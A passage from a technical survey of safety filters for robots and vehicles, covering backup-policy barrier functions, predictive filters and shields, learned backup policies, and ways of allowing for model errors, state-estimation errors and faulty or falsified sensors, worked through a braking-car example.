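Bhave and Khound's work also shows a failure that more training would not fix. To reuse one barrier on every map, they describe the drone's state relative to a single obstacle and evaluate the network once per obstacle. This works only if the relative coordinates contain everything that determines how they change. For a simpler aircraft moving in a vertical plane, they tried coordinates that left out the obstacle's direction. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from above can brake with its engines. One approaching from below can brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limits its deceleration. The barrier could not distinguish the two cases, and the aircraft flew into obstacles. Coordinates fixed to the drone's body avoided the problem for the 12-variable model, and the barrier worked on new maps without retraining.

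An unproved barrier can also be a starting candidate for a verifier, or a warning signal while a policy trains in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. The same is true of safety critics, which learn from experience how likely an action is to lead to failure. On hardware, such a barrier needs a second safeguard that does not rely on the network being right. Bhave and Khound add one by simulating a fixed backup policy forward in time during flight.

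## Using a backup policy instead of an explicit barrier

A backup policy like Bhave and Khound's can also replace the barrier. The engineer proves safety for only a small region of states and supplies a policy that can bring the machine back to it. At each step, the filter permits only actions after which the backup policy could still bring the machine back safely. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the small region is the set of states in which the car is stopped short of the wall.

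### From a small safe region to a large one

The small region, or base set, has to be control-invariant and lie inside the constraint set. Engineers usually place it around an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) gives a recipe for certifying a base set and uses it to keep a car from spinning when it brakes with its left and right wheels on different surfaces. The controller cancels the system's nonlinear terms and imposes stable linear dynamics. As in Clark's recipe, the Lyapunov equation then gives an ellipsoid. The engineer shrinks it until it fits inside the constraint set and the controller stays within the input limits everywhere in it. The controller may hit those limits outside the ellipsoid without affecting the proof.

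The filter then simulates the backup policy from the current state x over a horizon of T seconds. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that this simulation, the rollout, predicts after τ seconds. Let c be the constraint function, and let h_B be a function that is non-negative exactly on the base set. The barrier is

h(x) = min{ min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of c(φ(τ, x)), h_B(φ(T, x)) }

The first term is the smallest safety margin during the return. The second, the terminal margin, is non-negative only if the return ends in the base set. From any state with h ≥ 0, the backup policy reaches the base set safely and can then stay there, so these states form a control-invariant set. The barrier is implicit because it has no explicit formula, but a computer can evaluate it at any state. It resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, except that it is computed from the backup policy's actions instead of the best possible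 ones.

For the car, full braking from speed v takes v/4 seconds and leaves a gap of s − v²/8. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, the smallest gap in the rollout is therefore the car's explicit barrier. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with the same example.

Rolling out the backup policy can certify a set much larger than the base set. Gacsi and colleagues give the example dx/dt = x³ + u, with x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.75. Their base set is |x| ≤ 0.22. With a four-second horizon, the certified set extends from about −0.90 to 0.79, which is nearly all of the largest control-invariant set, from −0.91 to 0.79. Outside that largest set, no allowed u can counteract the drift x³.

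### Why the backup action is always available

The minimum in the formula has kinks where h cannot be differentiated. The filter therefore imposes one barrier condition on the predicted margin at each moment of the rollout and another on the terminal margin, rather than differentiating h itself. Chen and colleagues prove that satisfying all of these conditions also satisfies the condition on h.

To write each condition, the filter has to know how the present action changes a margin predicted for a fixed time in the future. If the car brakes fully now, it does exactly what the rollout assumed, and the prediction does not change. If it applies some other action u for a short time dt, its speed ends up (u + 4)dt higher than the rollout assumed. The gap predicted for τ seconds ahead then shrinks by τ(u + 4)dt, for any τ up to the moment the car stops. With α(h) = h and a predicted gap s_τ, the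 condition is

−τ(u + 4) + s_τ ≥ 0, or u ≤ −4 + s_τ/τ

At 10 m and 6 m/s, the rollout gives these limits:

| Time into the rollout | Predicted gap | Limit on the present action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | u ≤ 11 |
| 1.0 s | 6.0 m | u ≤ 2 |
| 1.5 s (car stops) | 5.5 m | u ≤ −0.33 |

The last limit is the tightest, and it equals the limit from the explicit barrier. The filter therefore makes the same change as before, from a proposed action of +2 to −0.33, but this method doesn't require a stopping-distance formula.

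Full braking satisfies every row, because u = −4 makes the first term zero and the predicted gaps are non-negative. The same argument works for any machine. If the machine follows its backup policy, the margins predicted for fixed future times do not change, so none of them can fall too fast. The end of the horizon moves forward, but the predicted state there is already in the base set, where the backup policy meets the terminal condition if the engineer has chosen that condition's rate function suitably. The backup action also respects the input limits, because the policy only outputs allowed actions. The program is therefore feasible at every certified state, which a high-order barrier does not guarantee.

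The rollout also solves the problem of the missing action, because the current action affects the gap predicted half a second ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a mild controllability condition, the predicted margins have relative degree one except at isolated singular points.

The machine may never have to carry out the backup manoeuvre. In Gacsi and colleagues' example, the backup policy alone drives x towards the centre, but the filtered system can approach the edge of the certified set and stay there.

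### What the rollout costs

At each step, a backup barrier needs a simulation, the sensitivities of the predicted states, and a constraint for every simulated moment, while an explicit barrier needs only one evaluation and one constraint. A sensitivity is the change in a predicted state per unit change in the current one. For the car, an extra 1 m/s now makes the gap predicted one second ahead 1 m smaller. A machine with 16 state variables has 256 sensitivities at every simulated moment, and the computer obtains them by solving a second differential equation alongside the one that predicts the states.

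Chen and colleagues timed both kinds of filter on a steered vehicle with three state variables. The filter with an explicit barrier solved its optimization program in about half a millisecond, while the backup version took 1.4 ms for the rollout and 3.6 ms for the program. On a drone model with 16 state variables, the backup version's times rose to 4.9 and 28.3 ms, which allows about 30 corrections per second. Neither of the explicit methods they compared, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and sums of squares, could produce a barrier for that drone. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) replaces the program with a closed-form blend of the proposed action and the backup action, for computers that cannot solve such a program in flight.

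The filter cannot impose infinitely many constraints, so it checks the rollout at a finite number of moments. Gacsi and colleagues warn that this may affect the guarantee. Chen and colleagues note that a limit on how fast the predicted states can change also limits the error between checks.

The backup policy and the horizon limit the size of the certified set. With a horizon of one second, the car's filter would reject every speed above 4 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because the rollout would end before the car stopped. If the backup policy only brakes, the filter also rejects states from which the car could swerve to safety. In a lane-keeping test, Chen and colleagues first used a policy that steered gently back to the centre at a set speed, and the certified set was clearly smaller than the Hamilton–Jacobi set. When they made the policy steer harder and slow to a stop, the two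 sets became almost identical.

The method still needs a model, which it uses to predict the whole return instead of one instant. Gacsi and colleagues therefore recommend a large base set and a short horizon, which saves computing time and leaves less time for prediction errors to grow. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses unknown model parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the estimated state, but both variants still start from a model.

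### Enlarging the base set with sums of squares

In August 2026, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* showed how to compute a larger base set offline. The method starts from a small base set and its controller. It searches for a second, polynomial controller and a polynomial V(t, x) of time and state, where the states with V(t, x) ≤ γ form a region that changes with time. Sum-of-squares conditions ensure that

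- V never increases along the motion, so the system stays in the moving region
- the region ends inside the old base set
- the initial region contains the old base set, lies inside the constraint set, and contains the region at all later times
- the polynomial controller respects the input limits throughout.

The initial region is then a valid new base set. The polynomial controller runs until the system reaches the old base set, and the original controller runs from then on. During operation, the filter can use a rollout to enlarge this new set further.

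As in other sum-of-squares synthesis, the search alternates between solving for V and solving for the controller and γ, and it may stop at a local optimum.

The paper tests the method on a system like the car, with a two-second horizon, and on a four-variable model of a drone's horizontal motion. In both cases the certified set grew noticeably and the filter started to intervene later, though only slightly so for the drone. The drone's model contains a sine, which the method replaces with a cubic polynomial, so the proof applies only to the approximate model unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

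### Predictive filters and shields

Two related filters also depend on a safe return, but choose their actions differently. At every step, the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, optimises a new sequence of actions that ends in a terminal safe set, so it needs no fixed backup policy outside that set. It keeps the first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. If it finds no full-length plan, it shortens the horizon so that the remainder of its last valid plan is still a solution. Because each plan is made for the current state, it can include braking or swerving as needed, and the filter can certify states that a filter with a single backup policy would reject. However, it must solve a larger optimisation problem, which is generally non-convex for nonlinear dynamics. Small model errors can also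 leave it without a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second problem with relaxed constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original problem can be solved.

Model-predictive shielding is simpler and needs no sensitivities or quadratic program. It simulates one step of the learned policy followed by the backup policy. If that trajectory is safe, the shield applies the learned policy's action unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action instead. On the car, such a shield would allow +2 m/s² until one more step would leave too little room to stop, and would then brake fully. Near the boundary, it can switch abruptly back and forth between the two policies.

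Both the shield and the backup barrier can interfere when the learned policy is already safe, because they test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the policy would. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares them with gatekeeper, a filter that looks for the longest time the policy can run such that switching to the backup afterwards is still safe. Gatekeeper accepts the policy in every state where the shield does.

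In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it, moving faster than the robot can. The backup policy retreats to a pocket in the side wall. The backup barrier left the policy's action unchanged in 28.8 per cent of steps, the shield in 55.3 per cent and gatekeeper in 87.5 per cent. Only with gatekeeper did the robot reach the goal, after waiting in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once. With the other two methods, it kept retreating to the pocket. These figures are averages over only five trials, and gatekeeper had to predict the motion of both the robot and the obstacle many seconds ahead. With a short search horizon, it behaves much like the shield.

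### Learning the backup policy

Better backup policies certify more states, but they are hard to design by hand for an agile machine. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains one with reinforcement learning. The network needs no separate proof, because the filter simulates each return to a base set around the equilibrium. Only that set, with its linear controller, needs a proof. If the rollout from a state fails, that state is not certified, so a poor network makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe.

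The first training phase rewards a safe return to the base set. The policy scores β^N if it gets there in N steps without a violation, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.98, a return in 10 steps scores 0.82 and one in 50 steps scores 0.36, so the policy learns to return quickly. The second phase freezes this backup policy and trains another policy for the task, with the backup filter as its last layer. On one data-centre graphics card, the first phase took 14 minutes for a steered vehicle and 40 minutes for a drone. The second phase took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the drone.

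Yun and colleagues trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested every policy in 1,000 simulated episodes. The reference paths were designed to leave the safe region, so no safe policy could follow them exactly. The vehicle, a unicycle model with three state variables, had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre, while its reference path swung out to 2.5 m. The learned backup policy could return safely from 33 per cent of the states on a test grid, compared with 23 per cent for a hand-designed one. This reduced the lateral tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 m, and there were no violations with either policy. Model-predictive shielding kept 97.8 per cent of episodes safe, and Yun and colleagues attribute its failures to rapid switching near the boundary.

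A separate test used a newly trained backup policy and lengthened the vehicle's backup horizon from one second to three. At 5 m/s, the new policy's certified set covered 98 per cent of the set computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

The drone has 10 state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. It had to fly a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m while staying below a ceiling at 3 m. The learned backup raised the share of test states with a safe return from 60 to 84 per cent overall, and from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent near the ceiling.

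| Method on the drone | Position error | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Backup filter, learned backup policy | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Backup filter, hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model-predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| High-order barrier filter | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations, no filter | 1.00 m | 47.3% |

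The high-order barrier did badly partly because thrust was the only control input in its condition. The drone's rotation affects its height through more derivatives than thrust does, so the filter could not tilt the drone to avoid the ceiling. The comparison with the hand-designed backup policy better isolates the benefit of learning the backup policy, since both methods used the same filter and second training phase.

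Yun and colleagues ran an ablation on the best-tracking drone policy to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training with it. When they removed the filter layer after training, the drone broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by about half a metre on average at its highest point. The policy had learned to fly with the filter's corrections and had not learned to stay below the ceiling without them. When they instead added the filter to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe but tracking was worse. Training with the filter gave errors in position, velocity and orientation that were 41–45 per cent lower than adding it afterwards.

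Each decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the drone. The drone's program had 110 constraints: 101 for the moments of the rollout, one for the base set and eight for the actuator limits. Adding two side walls raised the total to 312 and the time to 0.82 ms, and every episode was still safe. These times come from a graphics card far too large for a small drone to carry, so they don't show how fast the filter would run on board.

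The safety theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the machine starts in the certified set. Extending the theorem from sampled times to continuous motion also requires a fast enough control rate. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-based constraints, and hardware tests to future work.

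## Allowing for errors in the model and the measured state

Every filter described so far uses a dynamics model, given by f and g, to decide which actions to allow. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy because the model appears in the safety constraint. A filter with a wrong model, like one with an invalid barrier, keeps returning actions with no warning that they may be unsafe.

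### How a model error enters the constraint

Let f̂ and ĝ be the model that the filter uses, and f and g the dynamics of the real machine. Taylor and colleagues split the true rate of change of h into the modelled rate and two error terms:

dh/dt = (modelled rate) + b(x) + a(x)·u

Here b is the gradient of h times f − f̂, the effect of error in the modelled drift, and a is the gradient of h times g − ĝ, the effect of error in the modelled actuation. The filter checks only the modelled rate of change of h.

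Suppose the example car's worn brakes deliver three quarters of the commanded force. The model's drift term is correct, so b = 0. The model has L_g h = −v/4, but under braking the real value is −3v/16, so a = v/16. In the model, full braking (u = −4) holds h constant, but on the real car h falls at v/4 metres per second.

If the car starts 4.5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, h = s − v²/8 is zero and the filter immediately commands full braking. But the car slows at 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 m/s². After 4.5 m its squared speed is 6² − 2 × 3 × 4.5 = 9, so it hits the wall at 3 m/s, with h at −1.125.

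A barrier built for 3 m/s², h = s − v²/6, needs a gap of 6 m at this speed. The constraint must also use the car's actual braking, because changing the barrier alone does not prevent the crash. If ĝ still describes healthy brakes, the filter commands only −3 at the edge of the new certified set, and the brakes deliver 2.25 m/s². As h falls below zero, the command grows to −4, but the brakes then deliver 3 m/s², which can only hold h constant. With α(h) = h, the car still hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s.

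### How far h can fall

Suppose that the true rate of h is never more than ε below the modelled rate. With α(h) = γh, the filter keeps the modelled rate at or above −γh, so

dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε

Now let z = h + ε/γ. Since ε/γ is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes dz/dt ≥ −γz. This is the ordinary barrier condition for z, so z stays at or above zero if it starts there. The guarantee therefore weakens from h ≥ 0 to

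h ≥ −ε/γ

The action of the robot beside the pillar is its velocity. If wheel slip can add 0.2 m/s towards the pillar, the bound allows h to fall to −0.2 m with γ = 1 and to −0.1 m with γ = 2. An engineer who knows ε can prevent the collision by subtracting ε from the left side of the barrier condition. Because γh − ε = γ(h − ε/γ), this has the same effect as moving the edge of the certified set away from the pillar by ε/γ.

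A large γ makes this margin small, at the price of later and sharper corrections.

The bound also requires the program to stay feasible while h is between −ε/γ and 0. The robot can satisfy this by backing away from the pillar, but the car cannot, since no amount of braking raises h once it is negative. At 6 m/s the worn brakes give ε = 1.5. With γ = 10, the bound would keep h from falling below −0.15 m, but h drops to −1.125 m because the car was already braking as hard as it could.

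### Input-to-state safety

Control theorists study this gradual loss of safety under the name input-to-state safety. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) credits the idea to Romdlony and Jayawardhana, who adapted it from an older theory of stability under disturbances. A system is input-to-state safe if, under any disturbance of size at most δ, it stays within a set slightly larger than the original safe set. The extra width grows with δ and is zero when δ is zero.

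The theory treats the disturbance d as an addition to the action, so the machine receives u + d. The car's worn brakes fit this description, with d = −0.25u, which reaches 1 m/s² under full braking. The disturbance can lower the rate of change of h by up to ‖L_g h‖δ, which may be very large where the action strongly affects that rate.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) counters this by adding (L_g h)ᵀ to a command that is already safe. The addition pushes in the direction that raises h fastest, and pushes hardest where a disturbance does most damage. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, divide the addition by a positive constant, here written κ. The barrier condition becomes

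L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/κ

Write p for ‖L_g h‖. Under the worst disturbance, the true rate of h is at least −α(h) + p²/κ − pδ. The last two terms together are lowest at p = κδ/2, where they equal −κδ²/4. So ε is at most κδ²/4 whatever the value of L_g h, and with α(h) = γh,

h ≥ −κδ²/(4γ)

The filter does not need δ to apply this condition. Someone who later learns the size of the disturbance can work out how far h could have fallen.

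Alan and colleagues test it on a system with the car's dynamics and the barrier h = s − v, which is the second function in the car's high-order chain when k₁ = 1. A disturbance of 3 sin t makes the unmodified controller leave the certified set repeatedly. With the added term, the bound is h ≥ −2.25 for κ = 1 and h ≥ −0.225 for κ = 0.1. But the smaller κ reduces performance much more. Without a disturbance, the original controller stops the car 1 m from the wall, and the added term moves the stopping point to 2 m for κ = 1 and 11 m for κ = 0.1.

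They fix this by letting κ grow with h, so that the extra push is strong near the boundary and fades further inside. For example, κ = e^(0.2h − 2) gives the same push at the boundary as the constant κ = e^(−2), about 7.4 m/s², but the car comes to rest 4.2 m from the wall instead of 8.4 m.

Few cars can brake at 7.4 m/s² on top of what the task already requires. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive how small κ can be when the actuators have limits:

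κ ≥ ‖L_g h‖² / (L_f h + α(h) + the largest L_g h·u that the actuators allow)

The denominator is the amount by which the best allowed action exceeds the ordinary barrier condition. If it is zero, no finite κ works. For the barrier s − v²/8 it is zero all along the edge of the certified set, because full braking only just meets the condition there. The barrier s − v²/6 leaves some braking in reserve on a car that can brake at 4 m/s², so any κ of at least 2 is feasible throughout the certified set for speeds up to 6 m/s.

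Earlier work chose κ by trial and error and checked it in particular scenarios. Li and colleagues give κ the form κ₀e^(λh), whose logarithm is linear in ln κ₀ and λ, so a linear program can choose both parameters offline. They check the limit at sample states spaced closely enough to cover the whole certified set.

### Margins for the worst case

When the disturbance acts on the state directly, the simplest remedy is to assume that it always does the most harm. Kang and colleagues' robust barriers, the subject of their verification method, add a term J(x)w to the dynamics, where w is unknown but no longer than M. The worst w points straight against the gradient of h and lowers its rate by M‖L_J h‖, where L_J h is the gradient times J. The robust barrier condition is therefore

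L_f h + L_g h·u − M‖L_J h‖ + α(h) ≥ 0

The new term depends only on the state, so the filter remains a quadratic program with one more number to compute. Kang and colleagues verify a robust barrier by using exact optimality conditions to solve the inner optimization problems over disturbance and action.

The guarantee is as strong as the original if M is right, and the method needs no data from the running machine. But the machine must always act as cautiously as the worst case requires. A car designed for worn brakes keeps the longer gap even when its brakes are new. Taylor and colleagues give this excess caution as their reason for learning the error instead of bounding it.

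### Bounding the error with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a standard deviation σ along with each estimate μ. The standard deviation is small near states where the machine has collected data and grows further away. Cheng and colleagues use one to estimate the part of the dynamics missing from the filter's model. For a linear barrier h = pᵀx + q, their filter requires

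pᵀ(f + gu + μ) + q − k|p|ᵀσ ≥ (1 − η)h

where f and g predict the next state, and |p| takes the absolute value of each entry of p. The term with k is a margin for uncertainty, and k = 2 corresponds to about 95 per cent confidence. Early in training the intervals are wide and the filter is cautious. As data arrive, σ shrinks and the filter allows more.

If the slack in this program never exceeds ε, including just outside the certified set, then h stays at or above −ε/η with the chosen confidence. This is a discrete-time version of the earlier bound.

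In the pendulum test, Cheng and colleagues gave the filter values for the pendulum's mass and length that were both 40 per cent too high. The pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. With the filter, two standard RL algorithms (TRPO and DDPG) kept it there throughout training, but without the filter both let it go far outside that limit. In the traffic test, the filter's model left out the car's drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. The filtered car still always kept its 2 m distance, whereas almost all the unfiltered runs had collisions, including late in training.

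These results are encouraging, but the theory does not fully cover them. The Gaussian process estimates an error that depends only on the state, whereas a wrong mass and length also change the effect of torque. In the pendulum test, one unit of torque added about 2.7 times as much angular acceleration to the real pendulum as to the modelled one. A guarantee for a whole run also needs wider intervals that hold at all the visited states together. If each of 100 predictions had an independent 95 per cent chance of lying within its interval, all 100 would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

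Computation also limits the method, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process is proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. They also assume that a barrier valid for the real machine is already available.

### Learning the error in the barrier's rate

Errors in f and g affect the filter only through the rate of change of h. For a drone with 12 state variables and four actions, these errors comprise 60 unknown functions, but a and b, which describe their effect on that rate, comprise only five. To learn a and b directly, Taylor and colleagues run the machine, record h, differentiate it numerically, and train neural networks to predict the gap between the measured and modelled rates. The filter then adds the learned terms to its constraint, which stays linear in u.

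One batch of data is rarely enough, because the corrected filter takes the machine to states that the first runs did not visit. Taylor and colleagues therefore alternate between running the machine and retraining. In simulation, they blend the new controller with the old one and give the new one more weight after each run, so that behaviour changes gradually.

The method was tested on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. In simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed from those in the filter's model by up to 15 per cent, and h fell below zero twice. After ten training runs, h stayed positive. On the physical Segway, the barrier limited the pitch rate. The Segway violated that limit before training, but stayed within it on the same task after training on data from three runs.

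The learned terms have no error bound, so this is evidence from particular runs, not a proof. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) treats the error left after learning as a disturbance and uses its worst-case value to compute a lower bound on h. On a Segway, learning reduced that value, which tightened the bound.

A more serious limit is the assumption that any barrier valid for the model is also valid for the real machine. The car with worn brakes violates this assumption. Perfect learning would give the filter a = v/16, and at h = 0 the corrected constraint would then require u ≤ −5.33. The brakes accept no command below −4, so the program would be infeasible, because learning would correct the constraint without correcting the certified set.

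Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use RL to learn the same kind of correction for several constraints at once. They test it on RABBIT, a simulated two-legged robot that walks on randomly spaced stepping stones. Two barriers keep its swinging foot over the next stone, and further constraints keep its feet from slipping. Every part of the simulated robot has twice the mass and inertia that the controller's model assumes. The reward penalises falls and differences between the predicted and measured rates.

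With the uncorrected model, the robot missed the permitted step length after 5.6 steps on average. After 133 training episodes of about 34 seconds each, it completed a 20-step test with every foot on a stone. The corrections also worked when the robot had its original mass and carried a load of 43–72 kg, which it had not encountered in training. Success at the lower end of that range is as notable as at the upper end, because corrections learned for a robot twice as heavy probably suit a heavily loaded robot better than a lightly loaded one.

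The learning phase is not safe, because the robot has to walk, and sometimes fall, to produce its data. It also has to stay up long enough to learn. When the real robot had 0.7 times the modelled mass and inertia, learning succeeded even though the original controller failed after one step. At 0.5 times, the original controller failed after 0.06 seconds, and training failed too. Learning also does not guarantee that the program is feasible, although Choi and colleagues found that infeasibility became much rarer.

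### Disturbance observers and adaptive barriers

A disturbance observer estimates the error while the machine runs, without a training phase. Kushwaha and Biron count barriers that use such observers among the developments of 2023–2025 that earlier reviews missed. For the car, the observer compares the measured change in speed with the change the model predicts, and attributes the difference to an unknown acceleration w. Its estimate ŵ moves towards w at a rate L(w − ŵ), where the engineer chooses the gain L.

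If w changes by at most r per second, the estimation error settles to at most r/L, because at that size the correction keeps up with the change. With r = 0.2 m/s² per second and L = 5 per second, the error settles to at most 0.04 m/s². The filter adds ŵ to its model and keeps a margin only for the remaining error, so the margin can be much smaller than in a filter designed for the largest possible w. The margin must be larger until the estimate settles. A higher L makes the estimate track w faster but amplifies sensor noise.

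This works well for a headwind or a slope, which affect the car all the time, but badly for worn brakes. Worn brakes lose a fraction of the commanded braking, so they cause no error until the car brakes, and by then it may already be too close to the wall. Briefly testing the brakes far from any obstacle would reveal the problem in time.

Adaptive barriers suit errors with a known form and an unknown constant. Suppose that the true rate of h contains a term Y(x)θ, where Y is known and θ is not. For a car on a hill, θ is the downhill acceleration and Y = −v/4. The filter uses an estimate θ̂ and changes it at the rate −λY. Consider

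H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2λ)

The update of θ̂ adds the term −Y(θ − θ̂) to the derivative of H, which exactly cancels the effect of the wrong estimate on the rate of h. If the filter keeps the estimated rate of h at or above zero, H never decreases. Since h is at least H, the machine stays safe if it starts with h ≥ (θ − θ̂)²/(2λ). For an initial error of 1 m/s² and λ = 2, the required starting margin is 0.25 m.

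The estimate doesn't have to converge to the true value. On the hill, θ̂ rises whenever the car moves towards the wall, whatever the real slope, until it reaches the highest value the engineer considers possible. This makes the filter steadily more conservative, when its rule that the estimated h must never fall is already too strict. Later versions restore the rate function α by keeping a fixed margin for the largest parameter error, and use measurements to narrow the range of θ. Taylor and colleagues note that adaptive methods can handle arbitrarily large parameter errors, but only for a restricted class of model uncertainty.

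The methods place very different demands on the engineer and the machine:

| Method | What the engineer must supply | Data | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | A bound on the error | None | One more term in the constraint |
| Gaussian process | A statistical model that suits the error | States and actions from the running machine | Refitting, at a cost that grows with the cube of the data |
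| Learned rate error | A barrier valid for the real machine | Repeated runs, some of them possibly unsafe | Training, then one network evaluation per step |
| Disturbance observer | A limit on how fast the disturbance changes | Current sensor readings | One small differential equation |
| Adaptive barrier | The form of the error and a range for its constants | Current state, plus measurements if the range is to narrow | One small differential equation per constant |

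In each case the actuators still need enough strength to meet the corrected constraint.

### Filtering a simplified model

A humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom has at least 58 state variables, a position and a velocity for each. No synthesis method described so far can handle its full dynamics. Engineers often design the filter for a reduced-order model instead, which keeps only the variables relevant to the constraint. To keep the robot from hitting a pillar, the filter can treat it as a point that moves at the commanded velocity. The policy proposes a velocity, the filter corrects it, and a lower-level controller moves the legs to produce it.

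The filter's guarantee then depends on how well the legs follow the command. Let e be the difference between the actual and commanded velocities. Because h is the distance to the pillar, the tracking error can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖e‖. If ‖e‖ never exceeds E, the earlier bound applies, and h stays at or above −E/γ.

A better result is possible if the lower-level controller removes the error quickly. Suppose that ‖e‖ falls at least as fast as E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is its initial value and λ is now the tracking rate. Solving dh/dt ≥ −γh − E₀e^(−λt) for λ > γ shows that h never becomes negative if

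h(0) ≥ E₀/(λ − γ)

For an initial error of 2 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the robot needs 0.5 m of clearance at the start if its controller has λ = 5, and 4 m if λ = 1.5. The legs therefore have to respond clearly faster than the filter lets the robot approach the pillar. This clearance serves as the stopping distance, which the simple model leaves out because it treats the robot as a point with a commanded velocity, which can stop instantly.

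The lower-level controller has to achieve this rate on every floor and at every speed the robot will encounter, while the filter keeps changing the command. When that controller is a learned policy, engineers usually have only measurements of its tracking error. Limiting how fast the command can change helps, but the filter must include this limit in its constraints, because smoothing the command afterwards could undo a correction. The barrier also protects only against hazards that the simple model represents, so it keeps the robot away from the pillar but doesn't prevent it from falling over.

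### Errors in the measured state

Even a perfect model gives the wrong constraint if the filter evaluates it at the wrong state. If the car's distance sensor reads 0.5 m too high, the car follows a braking curve that ends 0.5 m beyond the wall and hits the wall at 2 m/s. If the measured speed is 5.5 m/s but the true speed is 6 m/s, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by 0.7 m.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider machines that estimate their state from complex measurements such as camera images. Ideally, the chosen action would satisfy the barrier condition at every state consistent with the measurement. That is hard to compute, so they bound how much the terms of the condition can change within the estimation error. If the error is at most ε, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are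 Lipschitz constants, meaning the largest rates at which L_f h, α(h) and L_g h change with the state, their condition at the estimated state is

L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖)

The margin grows with the size of the action because the action's effect is uncertain. This turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex but somewhat harder to solve.

For the car at speeds up to 6 m/s with α(h) = h, the constants are 1, 1.80 and 0.25. An estimation error of up to 0.2, measured over gap and speed together, tightens the limit at 10 m and 6 m/s from −0.33 to −0.73. At the edge of the original certified set, the car already needs full braking and has none left to meet the added margin, so a barrier that is valid for exact measurements may be invalid for uncertain ones. Dean and colleagues also compute how much error is tolerable at each state, and use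 a model of a learned estimator to find where training data must be densest. In that model, part of the estimator's error falls with the square root of the number of nearby samples, so halving that part takes four times as many samples.

In a test of the method, a simulated Segway estimated its position and pitch from a 15 Hz video feed, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. With an ordinary barrier filter, the Segway left its safe set. The robust filter, designed for estimation errors up to 0.2, kept it inside. The run supports the method but does not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the largest estimation error was 0.201 and the Lipschitz constants came from a grid of sampled states. The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, which fails when something blocks the camera.

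### Faulty and falsified sensors

Measurement-robust barriers need a bound on the error, but a broken sensor or one with falsified readings can be wrong by any amount. Clark, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks*, instead assume a limit on which sensors can be wrong at once. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines.) They list the possible fault patterns and, for each one, run a state estimator that ignores the affected sensors. The filter then imposes one linear constraint per estimator.

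Suppose the car has an accurate speed reading and three distance sensors, at most one of which is faulty. Each estimator ignores one sensor and averages the other two. If the readings are 10, 10 and 14 m, the three estimates are 12, 12 and 10 m. The constraint from the 10 m estimate is the tightest, so the car brakes as if the wall were 10 m away. The filter doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because one estimator always ignores it and the filter's action satisfies the constraints from all three estimators.

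This approach makes the filter more cautious and requires more computation. If the third reading is 6 m instead of 14, two of the estimates drop to 8 m and the car brakes harder than it needs to. The number of estimators grows quickly, from 45 for two possible faults among 10 sensors to 4,845 for four among 20. The constraints can also conflict when different estimates require opposite actions, as happened with the robot between two people.

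The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of compromised sensors, as the project page *Resilient CPS* states, and that the remaining sensors are enough to estimate the state. Three sensors that share a power supply or software may all fail together, and the guarantee would then no longer apply, however well the filter works.

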